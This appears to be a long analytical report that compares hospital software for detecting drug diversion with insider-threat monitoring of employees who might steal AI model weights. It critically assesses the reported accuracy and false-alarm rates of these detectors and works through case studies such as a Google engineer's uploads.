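In *Validation of a System to Detect Scheduled Drug Diversion* (2011), Epstein, Gratch and colleagues reported on a more selective method for detecting diversion by anaesthesia staff, which they had first described in 2007. A department at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia had used it for four years, according to the journal's press release, *Data from Drug-Dispensing Carts Can Lead to Identification of Drug Abusers* (Newswise, 2011). The system counted only atypical transactions, such as withdrawing a drug for a patient who had already left the operating theatre. Busy anaesthetists have good reason to withdraw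 a lot of fentanyl, but they seldom have reason to withdraw it for a patient who has left. Each month the department reviewed the records of anyone more than two standard deviations above the norm.

The reviews exposed two diverters whom nobody had suspected, including the clinician who disguised stolen morphine as waste. Both eventually confessed and entered treatment. A third person with a high score turned out to keep careless records. The department also checked two staff members who had used recreational drugs outside work and found no evidence that they were stealing from the hospital.

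Two of the three people seriously suspected were thieves, which is a good result, although a quick look at the records had already ruled out an unstated number of other flags. Nobody knows how many diverters the system missed. Epstein and colleagues warned that it was only a screening tool and shouldn't be "the sole indicator for an intervention".

A decade later, the hospitals that Knight and colleagues interviewed still relied on daily discrepancy reports and monthly usage reports from their cabinets, and on staff who noticed that a colleague seemed impaired. The pharmacy did most of the investigating, even though most of the thefts happened in other departments.

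### Five linked record systems

Knight and colleagues collected records from ten US hospitals in four health systems, with 3,232 staffed beds between them. They combined up to five sources: patients' medical records, cabinet logs, the pharmacy's inventory, wholesalers' sales records and staff time clocks. One health system supplied neither wholesaler nor time-clock records.

The combined records allow comparisons that no single system can make.

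| Records compared | What a mismatch might reveal |
|---|---|
| Wholesaler's shipments and the pharmacy's receipts | Theft by a courier or by whoever received the delivery |
| Drugs leaving the pharmacy and drugs loaded into cabinets | Theft by a technician on the way to the ward |
| Withdrawals, doses charted and waste | Theft by a nurse or anaesthetist |
| Drug transactions and the time clock | Someone handling drugs while off duty |
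| Withdrawals and patients' pain scores | More of a drug than the patient's pain would explain |

Some of these comparisons use records that are harder to falsify than others. A nurse can't easily change the wholesaler's records, but does write down the patient's pain score. Karen Kobelski, a vice president at the software company Wolters Kluwer, explains in *Drugs Stolen From Hospitals Remains a Stubborn Problem* that thieves "record higher pain scores than the patient actually states".

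Joining the records took a lot of work. The same drug had a different identification number in each system, and a nurse might appear under a married name in one and a maiden name in another. The team also had to make sure the database kept withdrawals with no matching dose, since investigators most want to see those.

Even a highly computerised health service may lack the records to join. *User Experiences of Electronic Controlled Substance Surveillance Among Health Care Professionals*, a 2026 Finnish survey, reports that Finland's specialist hospitals had full electronic patient records by the early 2010s but still tracked controlled drugs largely on paper. A new records system, introduced between 2018 and 2021, allowed them to switch to electronic tracking.

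Once they had joined the records, Knight and colleagues tested ten warning signs for each transaction:

- **Timing:** a dose given, or waste destroyed, more than four hours after the withdrawal.
- **Quantity:** no dose charted, only part of it charted, only part of the remainder wasted or returned, a full dose wasted, or several doses wasted together.
- **Practice:** a drug handed to a colleague, drugs given in the wrong order, or the wrong drug charted.

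All ten can have innocent causes. A nurse who can't find a witness will waste a drug late, and a patient may refuse a dose after the nurse has drawn it up.

### What the 96.6 per cent measures

A machine-learning model of this kind learns from labelled examples. To detect theft, it would ideally learn from thousands of transactions that investigators had confirmed as either theft or legitimate, but no hospital is likely to have that many.

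Knight and colleagues first asked experienced investigators to rank the warning signs, and used the answers to label some transactions as high-risk. The model scored well, but the team attributed this largely to confirmation bias and to the model fitting the survey answers too closely. They then replaced the survey with a simple rule that labelled as high-risk any transaction in the 98th percentile, roughly the riskiest 2 per cent. They trained the model on 60 per cent of a sample of transactions and tested it on the rest.

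In that test the model had 96.6 per cent sensitivity, 95.9 per cent specificity and 96.3 per cent accuracy. These figures measure only how well the model matched the rule, because nobody had confirmed that any of the transactions was a theft. A model could match the rule perfectly and still miss every thief who avoided the ten warning signs.

The three percentages also imply that roughly half of the test transactions were high-risk. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share of transactions that were high-risk. If that share had been only 2 per cent, accuracy would have been 95.9 per cent instead of 96.3. Knight and colleagues say they included extra high-risk transactions to give the model more to learn from, and they seem to have tested it on a similar mixture. Such transactions are much rarer in a real hospital, so a larger share of the flags would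 be wrong.

*Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste*, published in 2024, leaves out these qualifications. In a passage about detecting diversion, it credits the method with "more than 95% accuracy, specificity, and sensitivity". A hospital manager could reasonably take that to mean that the software catches 95 per cent of thieves, but nobody has measured what share it catches.

### The 22 known cases

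The study's main test did use real thefts. Three of the health systems listed 22 nurses they had already caught, and the researchers didn't know the nurses' identities. The team then ran the model on 8 to 24 months of past records, covering 27.9 million transactions by 20,796 nurses, pharmacy staff and anaesthesia staff. For each of the 22, they compared the date of the first high-risk alert with the date the hospital began investigating.

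The software had flagged every one of them before the hospital did.

| Health system | Known cases | Mean days earlier | Median days earlier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont Healthcare | 9 | 288 | 291 | 25 to 579 |
| Scripps Health | 7 | 71 | 86 | 7 to 144 |
| Third system (unnamed) | 6 | 71 | 61 | 31 to 151 |
| All | 22 | 160 | 74 | 7 to 579 |

The overall mean of 160 days is high largely because five of Piedmont's nine alerts came more than nine months early. The mean for the other 13 cases was 71 days.

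These gains assume that a hospital would have acted on the first alert. Software that flagged every transaction would also have detected all 22 nurses, and sooner. A hospital can't tell whether the model did better than that without knowing how often it flagged the other 20,774 people. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure specificity in this part of the study and that future versions should produce fewer alerts.

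The paper doesn't give the total number of alerts either. If the model flagged 2 per cent of transactions, as the labelling rule did, it raised about 557,000 alerts, or 27 per person. If it also wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of the ordinary transactions, the rate in the earlier test, the total would be nearer 1.7 million, or 80 per person.

With that many alerts, an honest nurse would soon get one. If a nurse makes 100 transactions a month and the software flags 2 per cent of them at random, the chance of at least one alert in the first month is 87 per cent. Most nurses' first alerts would therefore fall near the beginning of the records, whether or not they stole anything.

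Many of the 22 first alerts fall near the start of the data. Six are footnoted as coming from the earliest data available, and about half date from roughly the first month. One alert at Piedmont came at 12.36 am on 1 January 2015, apparently within the first hour of the data. Knight and colleagues suggest that older records might have allowed earlier detection. It is just as possible that the software would have flagged almost anybody in those first weeks.

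Some of the later alerts may be more meaningful. Three nurses at Piedmont had their first alert in 2016 or 2017. If they had worked there since the start of 2015, alerts must have been much rarer than these estimates imply, and their alerts would be a useful warning. If the hospital had hired them shortly before, an early alert would again prove little. The paper doesn't give the dates when the nurses started work or began to steal.

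Hospitals had also caught all 22 by other means, so the test couldn't show whether the software finds thieves those methods miss. None of the 22 worked in anaesthesia or pharmacy.

Two of the paper's six authors, including Tom Knight, worked for Invistics, which sold the software under the name Flowlytics. Three others worked for health systems that took part. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the authors acknowledge most of these limits. But a company selling detection software has more to gain from measuring how many diverters it would have caught than how many honest staff it would have wrongly flagged.

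### Faster audits

The study's finding on investigation time is more convincing. A pharmacist who suspected someone first matched that person's cabinet withdrawals with patients' medical records. This took 4 to 20 hours by hand, and users reported that it took 10 to 30 minutes with the linked records.

Nobody seems to have timed the audits, so the exact saving is uncertain. But even the smallest gain these figures allow, from 4 hours to 30 minutes, is eightfold. Audits are faster because the computer has already matched the records, which doesn't depend on the model's risk scores. A hospital with linked records and no machine learning would therefore get most of the benefit.

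Quick audits could make risk scores less important. Auditing each of the 20,796 people in the study once would take between 3,500 and 10,400 hours with linked records, and at least 83,000 by hand. That is still a lot of work, but a hospital could audit a few people at random each week. Random audits are harder for a thief to avoid than a monthly report, because keeping withdrawals close to the ward's average doesn't help. An AI company could similarly link its records of logins, access approvals and file transfers, so that somebody could check an odd transfer of weights in minutes.

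Bluesight, which sells a competing program called ControlCheck, reports a similar trend. Hospitals completed investigations of discrepancies nearly 40 days faster than at the start of 2023, according to the company, while the number of investigations rose by 61 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Bluesight attributes most of that rise to more hospitals using software, so the two periods cover different sets of hospitals, and some of the improvement may reflect which hospitals joined.

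A 2025 report by Wolters Kluwer, which now owns Flowlytics, found that 71 per cent of organisations still relied on manual reconciliation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *From manual audits to machine learning*.

### A count of false alarms

Published counts of false alarms are rare. *Drug Diversion Monitoring 2023* (2023), a report on customers' opinions of these products, lists fewer false positives among the early benefits of newer software, but this is an impression rather than a measured rate.

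In *The Classification and Modification of A.I. Generated Drug Diversion Signals*, a student poster from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, Cuizon, Schmees and Canterbury examined alerts from a different program, made by LogicStream Health, at 15 hospitals and other facilities in Illinois, Missouri and Wisconsin. Between January and July 2022 the program raised 120,263 alerts. Staff reviewed 14,489 of them, or 12 per cent.

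The poster also gives results for 9,311 reviewed alerts, without explaining why this number is lower. Reviewers labelled 7,325 of them (79 per cent) as false positives. The poster prints 21.2 per cent beside that number, which is close to the share that reviewers didn't label false, so the students may have swapped the two percentages.

Even 79 per cent is only a rough guide. Reviewers chose which alerts to open and preferred some kinds to others. They may also have dismissed some real thefts and let some false alarms stand. Staff left more than 99 per cent of the alerts about late waste unprocessed, so a thief who set one off would very probably have got away with it. Cuizon and colleagues concluded that most types of alert needed adjusting.

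Hospitals have few people to read alerts. In Bluesight's *2025 Diversion Trends Report* (2025), 75 per cent of respondents said their facility had full-time staff for monitoring diversion, most commonly one or two people. The report covers over 700 confirmed cases in a year, and Pennic (2025), in *Bluesight 2025 Report*, says it draws on more than 266 million controlled-drug records. If both figures cover the same hospitals, there was about one confirmed case for every 380,000 records. Software that flagged 2 per cent of those records would raise about 7,600 alerts for each confirmed case, though some of those alerts would be about the thief's own records.

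### A theft that the software missed

In 2025 the software from the Knight study, by then renamed Sentri7, missed months of fentanyl theft by a nurse anaesthetist at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* draws on an order by the state's nursing board. The nurse began taking leftover fentanyl in March, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. On or around 30 June, colleagues saw him swaying with his eyes closed and slurring his words. He failed a drug test in the following days, and the hospital dismissed him.

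Erlanger then audited four months of his records. It found about five occasions when drugs were missing but Sentri7 hadn't flagged them, along with other mismatches between withdrawals and waste that the board said "should have been flagged". He must have stolen far more than five times. The records may well have balanced the other times, as they usually do when someone keeps the waste and charts it as destroyed.

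There are several possible explanations. The nursing board said the software was in an "initial learning phase". A Wolters Kluwer executive, who wasn't discussing Erlanger, told reporters that the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past records. Terri Vidals, a diversion consultant, wondered whether staff had used the software wrongly. Jacob Smith, who oversees drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found such software effective in emergency rooms and intensive care but less so in operating theatres, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. The hospital and the company declined to explain what happened.

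Smith's explanation fits the 2022 study's lack of known cases from anaesthesia. This gap is serious because, according to Bluesight, 30 per cent of confirmed diversion cases came from operating theatres.

One failure can't show how often the software fails. CBS News reports that more than 1,500 hospitals use ControlCheck and that 700 use the Sentri7 family of programs, which can include the diversion software. None of these hospitals has to report a malfunction to anyone. The three diversion specialists the reporters interviewed had never seen another such failure made public.

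The software had dozens of chances to flag the Erlanger nurse, but his colleagues noticed a problem first. Hospitals that use these programs therefore have good reason to keep their other checks. In Pharmacy Times' *Monitoring, Reporting, and the Future of AI in Drug Diversion Prevention Programs*, Deepika Nayyar of Hackensack Meridian Health says the hospital network also audits practice, checks purchases and reconciles dispensing records to catch what the software may miss.

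### After an alert

An investigation normally begins with an audit of the person's records to look for an ordinary explanation. Most alerts probably end there without the nurse hearing of them. Linked records help here too, because a 20-minute audit can clear an honest nurse before anybody else learns of the suspicion.

If the audit makes theft look more likely, investigators interview the person, the supervisor or both. Knight and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic estimate that about 75 per cent of investigations into suspected diversion end in a confession. They also want trained investigators and a group of department heads to confirm what the software found, partly to protect innocent staff.

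The hospital has to decide when to cut off the person's access to drugs. If it waits for proof, a nurse who may be impaired goes on treating patients, but if it acts on the first alert, colleagues will notice the absence and guess the reason. Epstein and colleagues recommended a graded response that depends on how strong the evidence is after a formal investigation.

Treatment often follows. *Workplace interventions for Finnish nurses*, a 2025 study of disciplinary decisions about nurses' substance use, found that addiction services were involved in most cases and occupational health services in half. Employers called the police most often over diversion and drunk or drugged driving. The study covered cases that had reached the regulator, so employers may deal with milder ones more quietly. In the Erlanger case, the nursing board put the nurse's licence on probation while he went to drug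 counselling, and he hasn't faced criminal charges over the thefts.

Patients may need tests as well, because someone who injects stolen drugs can contaminate a needle or vial that staff later use on a patient. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has linked diversion to at least 13 outbreaks since 1985, with more than 200 infections, mostly hepatitis C. *Tennessee's Drug Diversion Investigation Team* (Wren, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes a state team, formed in 2019, that assesses this risk whenever a licensed health worker has diverted drugs.

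A mistaken accusation can do lasting harm even when the investigation clears the accused. In *Nurse Cleared of Diverting Narcotics Considers Suing*, a nurse accused of diversion describes taking a breath test and a urine test, both of which were negative. The urine result took four days, although the hospital's own laboratory normally needed half an hour. Meanwhile, a co-worker told other staff and the resident doctors why the nurse had left the ward. The hospital concluded that the nurse hadn't taken any drugs, but nobody apologised.

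The hospital could have avoided most of this by hurrying the test and keeping the accusation confidential. A negative test doesn't rule out theft, since someone who steals drugs to sell may never take them, but it removes the most urgent reason for keeping a nurse away from patients.

Poor handling can also be expensive. National Law Review's *Costly Choices* (2021) describes Rebecca Denman, an Indiana obstetrician whom a nurse accused of drinking, not of stealing drugs. Denman sued the nurse, the hospital and the medical group for defamation and fraud, and a jury awarded her $4.75 million. The article blames the nurse's delay in reporting and the hospital's lack of protocols. Delay hurts an innocent person most, because a breath test can show a doctor was sober only if someone gives it that night.

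## Monitoring employees' computer activity for signs of theft

Diversion software searches a fairly narrow set of records, which exist mainly to track drugs. Traces of model weight theft are mixed in with everything else an engineer does on a computer, such as reading email, running tests and moving files between servers. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to detect thieves from records of this kind of activity. Their software works very well on data from simulated companies but much less well on data from real ones.

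### What companies log

The US military research project PRODIGAL shows what this kind of monitoring can collect. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) describe its data from about 5,500 people at an organisation they couldn't name. Software on the workstations recorded logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing, web addresses and running programs. This came to about 1,000 actions per person per day.

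The team condensed these records into more than 100 measurements, such as the number of computers someone logged in to and the share of their file activity that involved removable drives. Login and logoff times also show when people work.

The software needs a baseline of ordinary activity. If an engineer copies 40 files to a removable drive on a Tuesday, the software can compare that number with the engineer's other days, with everyone else's numbers that day, or with those of people in the same group that day. If the whole company was moving to new laptops, 40 files would look unusual for the engineer but normal among colleagues. Senator and colleagues got their best results by ranking each day against the same person's other days.

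If an engineer's job is to move model weights between servers, theft is hard to detect by looking for departures from the engineer's usual activity, because that activity already includes moving weights.

### Simulated companies and planted thieves

Testing a detector requires records that include known thieves, and few companies will share any. Many researchers therefore use the CERT insider-threat datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which contain simulated records of fictional companies. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how they generated 500 days of logs for a large organisation. Their simulated employees have friends, interests and a level of job satisfaction, and the dissatisfied ones become less punctual. Counter-intelligence experts advised on the simulated thefts. In one, an employee angry about layoffs uploads company documents to Dropbox.

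Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that they chose most settings by judgement, because they had no comparable real data, and that their logs were far cleaner than real ones. Researchers can use such data to confirm that a detector finds, say, the heaviest users of removable drives, but not to learn whether those people are more likely to be thieves.

In PRODIGAL, a separate team led by CERT staff instead invented thefts and added matching entries to the logs of suitable real employees. The team based the thefts on fictional narratives, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues explain in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. The detection team received the answers only after producing its results.

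The table compares two months of that experiment with two CERT releases, whose sizes come from *Insight-LLM* (2025).

| Test data | Ordinary activity | Employees | Insiders | Insiders per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2 | Simulated | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| CERT r5.2 | Simulated | 2,000 | 99 | 50 |
| PRODIGAL, September 2012 | Real | About 5,500 | 13 | 2.4 |
| PRODIGAL, October 2012 | Real | About 5,500 | 6 | 1.1 |

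In PRODIGAL's main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The best detector had an AUC of 0.979. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious day as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The October data held about 150,000 person-days (one person's activity on one day), and only 44 were malicious. Despite the first detector's high AUC, an analyst who read its 500 highest-ranked days would have found only five of the malicious days, and one who read 5,000 would have found 37. Another detector, designed for a plot much like this one, had a lower AUC of 0.806 in September but put 43 of that month's 98 malicious days in its top 500. The second detector is more useful for a company with few analysts.

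An investigation can start from a single suspicious day, so a detector doesn't need to flag every malicious day. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports on 16 months of data with 54 planted thefts. In the two October conspiracies, the first malicious day ranked 17th in one and 13th in the other. An analyst could check that many days in a reasonable time, but these ranks come from the best detector, which the team could identify only afterwards. When the team combined its detectors into one list, the AUC averaged 0.87 over the 41 planted thefts for which the paper reports it.

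The experiment couldn't measure the true false-alarm rate either, because the team treated all the real employees as innocent and nobody knew whether they were.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Detectors have since become almost perfect on CERT. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on it. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Yu and colleagues then simulated three 20-person organisations in which language models played the staff, and the average fell to 0.83. The methods also did considerably worse when conditions changed between training and testing. Even 0.83 may overstate how well they would work in practice, because about a fifth of the simulated log entries came from attacks, far more than in a real workplace.

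Other high scores need similar care. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained only on normal behaviour, and Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, quotes its accuracy as 96.61 per cent across several CERT releases combined. Accuracy isn't very informative when theft is rare, because software that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 99.98 per cent of the individual actions in CERT r4.2. Flynt also tested ten language models on a new simulated company with three insiders. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised.

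Researchers keep using the synthetic CERT dataset because labelled real data is hard to get, as *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes. But CERT is sometimes mistaken for real data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes it as a real enterprise dataset, which could lead readers to give its results too much weight.

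*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests similar methods on simulated and real logs. On the simulated CERT logs, simple baselines found 89 per cent of the attacks but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining signals cut false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day but found just under half of the attacks. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the baselines raised 32,000 signals a day, because people constantly log in to machines they haven't used before. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the software found the staged attackers only once. The Los Alamos test used only one kind of log, so a company that combined several might do better.

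Google has published the most realistic test. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that the company has used since 2018. When someone opens a file, the detector compares that person's colleagues with the people who usually open the file. If a marketing manager opens a chip design that only hardware engineers read, the detector gives a high suspicion score, even for that single file.

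Fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four targets was AI research, including model weights. If analysts had audited the ten people whose activity ranked as most suspicious each day, they would have found three or four of the 15. That is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, although it could take as many as 140 audits over the two weeks. With so few volunteers, the true detection rate could be from about 5 to 55 per cent.

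Auditing individual events would take more work. Facade's lowest false-positive rate, for the staged event that was easiest to spot, was 0.0003 per cent. Google records about ten billion events a year, so even that rate would produce roughly 80 false alarms a day.

Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect theft that looks like everyday work and is unsuitable for catching people who take files directly related to their own job. It may therefore catch a salesperson who goes looking for model weights, but probably not an engineer who trains the model. It also doesn't cover AI agents, which have no colleagues to compare them with.

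### One thief among 2,000 staff

Even a much better detector would have trouble because theft is rare. As an illustration, suppose a hospital and an AI company each test 2,000 staff using a detector with the 96.6 per cent sensitivity and 95.9 per cent specificity from Knight and colleagues' study.

| | Hospital with 20 diverters | AI company with one weight thief |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged | About 19 | Probably 1 |
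| Innocent people flagged | 81 | 82 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19 per cent | About 1 per cent |

The hospital's investigators find a thief in about one in five cases, whereas the company's investigators have to clear about 82 innocent employees to find one. They would clear about as many in a year with no thief. If the company repeated the test every month and its errors were random, about 40 per cent of innocent employees would be flagged at least once a year. For half the flagged employees to be thieves, the test's specificity would have to be about 99.95 per cent.

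Restricting access makes monitoring much easier. Under RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), at most 20 people may copy the weights. A test of those 20 would flag fewer than one innocent person on average, and an investigator could read all their transfers each week without scoring them. However, 20 people with different jobs are hard to compare with one another, as are the staff of a small hospital ward, and a thief outside the group might find a stray copy.

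A company could also watch people who have resigned, since theft may be more common among them. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the security company DTEX that 15 per cent of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property. That category includes much more than model weights, so the rate for weights is presumably far lower.

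### Repeated theft and single theft

Even software that detects theft slowly can be worth having in a hospital, because many diverters keep stealing to feed an addiction. In Knight and colleagues' study, detection came an average of 160 days earlier. If a nurse takes two doses a week, that would prevent the theft of about 46 doses.

A weight thief may steal only once, and quickly. Copying 1 terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. An analyst who reads the alert the next morning can only help identify the thief and preserve evidence. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that human review of every flagged event is too slow during a real attack, and suggests that AI agents could do more of the reviewing. It also acknowledges that existing rules and learned models both produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

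Monitoring can still stop a theft if the thief spends days searching for files or requesting access. Some insiders steal slowly, like Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files over about a year. A low limit on outgoing data would also stretch those 13 minutes into days.

### Few confirmed cases

Hospitals can check their software against confirmed thefts, of which Bluesight counted more than 700 in a year, but AI companies have almost no confirmed thefts to use. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes one of the few public cases, an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, which might not have left anything unusual in file logs. In 2013, Glasser and Lindauer had already called technical logs of real insider theft "rare or non-existent."

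This shortage hinders testing a detector more than training it. Kantchelian and colleagues expect the next insider to differ from earlier ones anyway, so they train Facade only on activity they assume is innocent. But without real cases, a company can't learn what share of thefts its detector would miss.

### Staged thefts, decoys and fixed rules

A company can partly make up for a lack of real cases by staging thefts, as Google did, but the results depend on who plays the thief. Google's volunteers searched outside their own field and were told not to take any data out, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether monitoring would catch an engineer copying weights they already use. A better test would recruit people from that engineer's team and have them try to remove a harmless file as large as the weights. It should also measure how long someone takes to act on the alert.

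A company that stages ten thefts to test its monitoring and catches all ten could still be missing about a quarter of such thefts, because ten is a small sample. The volunteers who play the thieves also know they won't go to prison, so they may be bolder than a real thief.

Another substitute is a decoy, a file or system that no one has any reason to access. Accessing it is therefore better evidence of theft than an unusual login. But staff sometimes access decoys by accident, and a careful thief may recognise and avoid them. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models how many times someone must access a decoy before the organisation should treat them as malicious.

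A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose each of 2,000 innocent employees opens a decoy once every 20 years on average, while a thief searching for valuable files opens one a week.

| The company acts after | Innocent people flagged per year | Average time to flag the thief | Chance of flagging the thief within ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One touch | 98 | One week | 76 per cent |
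| Two touches | 2 | Two weeks | 42 per cent |

Mehrani and colleagues found that waiting for more evidence can reduce the total cost, but that acting on the first touch can be better when a theft would cost far more than a false accusation, as is probably true of weights. After one touch, the company could pause that person's access to the weights and ask why they opened the file, without accusing them of anything. In this example, that would happen about twice a week.

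Decoys catch people who have to search for the weights, but someone who works with the weights every day already knows where the real ones are. This may be one reason many of RAND's experts doubted that such traps work.

Fixed rules are a more promising way to detect those people. A rule might raise an alarm whenever anyone copies weights to a machine that isn't on an approved list, whatever that person normally does. Epstein and colleagues' count of atypical drug transactions worked in a similar way. Kantchelian and colleagues say that rules work very well against known behaviour, but that no one can write enough of them to cover a large company's systems. To protect weights, however, a company has to cover only a few files and a short list of permitted transfers.

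Rules need upkeep. When the company opens a new data centre, someone has to add it to the approved list, or every legitimate transfer there will raise an alarm. But a rule this simple can also block a copy instead of reporting it afterwards, which matters when a theft could take only 13 minutes.

### Privacy, trust and whistleblowers

Employees often see monitoring as a sign of distrust, according to Gelman and colleagues, who reviewed 120 sources on workplace surveillance. Some employers have given them good reason. German regulators fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping notes on the health and family problems of staff in Nuremberg. The French regulator fined an Amazon subsidiary €32 million for using warehouse scanners, which weren't designed for surveillance, to measure how fast people worked.

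Gelman and colleagues reply that employers should collect only what a stated risk requires and tell staff what they collect. Some laws already require disclosure, such as a Maine law enacted in 2026 under which employers must notify staff of monitoring and disclose it in job interviews. Gelman and colleagues also warn that excessive monitoring can produce so many alerts that employers miss the useful ones, so collecting less might improve security.

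PRODIGAL's results suggest, by contrast, that a system looking for odd behaviour in general benefits from knowing a lot about everybody. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 measurements that varied least, one detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Rules about access to weights mostly avoid this conflict with privacy, because a list of who copied which model doesn't include personal matters such as illness or divorce.

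Broad monitoring can also penalise people for behaviour that has an innocent cause. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation study of workplace suspicion, warns that behaviour resembling an insider threat may come from medical problems, family circumstances, a new role or neurodivergence. It recommends using scores only to decide where a human reviewer should look first, never to penalise anyone automatically.

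The objection about whistleblowers is harder to answer, because logs that help catch a thief can also identify someone who warns the public about danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT with access to staff Slack messages and email, which then suggests who could have leaked the information. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, but staff who have read the report may well hesitate to write down a concern.

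Their silence would harm security too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised concerns internally about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Colleagues noticed the Erlanger nurse before the software did. A company that frightens employees out of speaking up could lose more warnings than it gains from monitoring.

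A company could promise to use its security logs only to protect weights and other named secrets, but staff have little reason to believe a promise that managers can break in secret. Two-person approval would make the promise more credible. Before anyone searched an employee's messages, a second person from outside the security team would have to agree that the search concerned theft, and the system would record the request where neither person could delete it.

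## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI and two leaked models

AI companies have almost no confirmed thefts to test their monitoring against, but four public cases come fairly close. A Google engineer copied thousands of pages about the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. The weights of two models, Meta's LLaMA and one made by the French company Mistral, spread across the internet after the developers gave copies to outsiders.

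None of the four cases involved an employee stealing a leading company's closely guarded weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public in the year since.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped the chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential material on the chips, the software that coordinated them and the AI models they supported, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

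Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That averages about 25 documents a week. The documents described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers, and more than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. None of the charges concerned model weights.

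Google already had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It restricted the files to staff whose jobs related to them, and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also compared badge scans with login locations to flag anyone who seemed to be in two places at once.

Ding copied the files' contents into another format before uploading them, which prosecutors say helped him evade immediate detection. Google's Facade detector was also unlikely to catch him, because the files related to his own job. A limit on outgoing data probably wouldn't have stopped him either. Even at 1 megabyte per page, 14,000 pages come to 14 GB, less than 2 per cent of a 1-terabyte model, and he uploaded them over almost a year.

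Other signs appeared outside Google's network. In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October until the following March and met investors there for the start-up. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company. Google's employment agreement forbade outside work that competed with its business, but Google relied on him to report such work, and he never did.

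### Google's first alert

Google caught a later upload fairly quickly. The indictment gives this sequence for December 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December | Ding, who is in China, uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 4, 6 and 8 December | A colleague scans Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States |
| 8 December | A Google investigator asks Ding about the upload, and he signs a statement that he has deleted all his copies |
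| 14 December | Ding books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December | Ding resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, and finds the earlier uploads |

Ding told the investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He didn't mention the files he had taken the previous year. Google had only his signed statement as evidence that he had destroyed anything, much as a hospital has only a worker's own entry when nobody witnesses the disposal of leftover drugs.

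Google had independent evidence of the earlier uploads in its logs. Investigators found it when they searched Ding's network history on 29 December, 19 months after the first upload. A search on 8 December would have revealed the uploads three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

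Google may have had good reasons to treat the first alert as a minor breach. Employees sometimes save examples of their work, and assuming the worst each time would wrong many of them. But checking the person's earlier uploads is quick and doesn't require an accusation. Hospital investigators do much the same when they audit a nurse's past withdrawals after one odd transaction.

The badge scans show how a colleague can falsify a log. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as though he was at the office. A badge reader identifies the badge but not the person holding it. Google discovered the deception only when investigators watched footage from the entrance camera, an independent record that Ding couldn't alter.

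### The verdict, the sentence and the appeal

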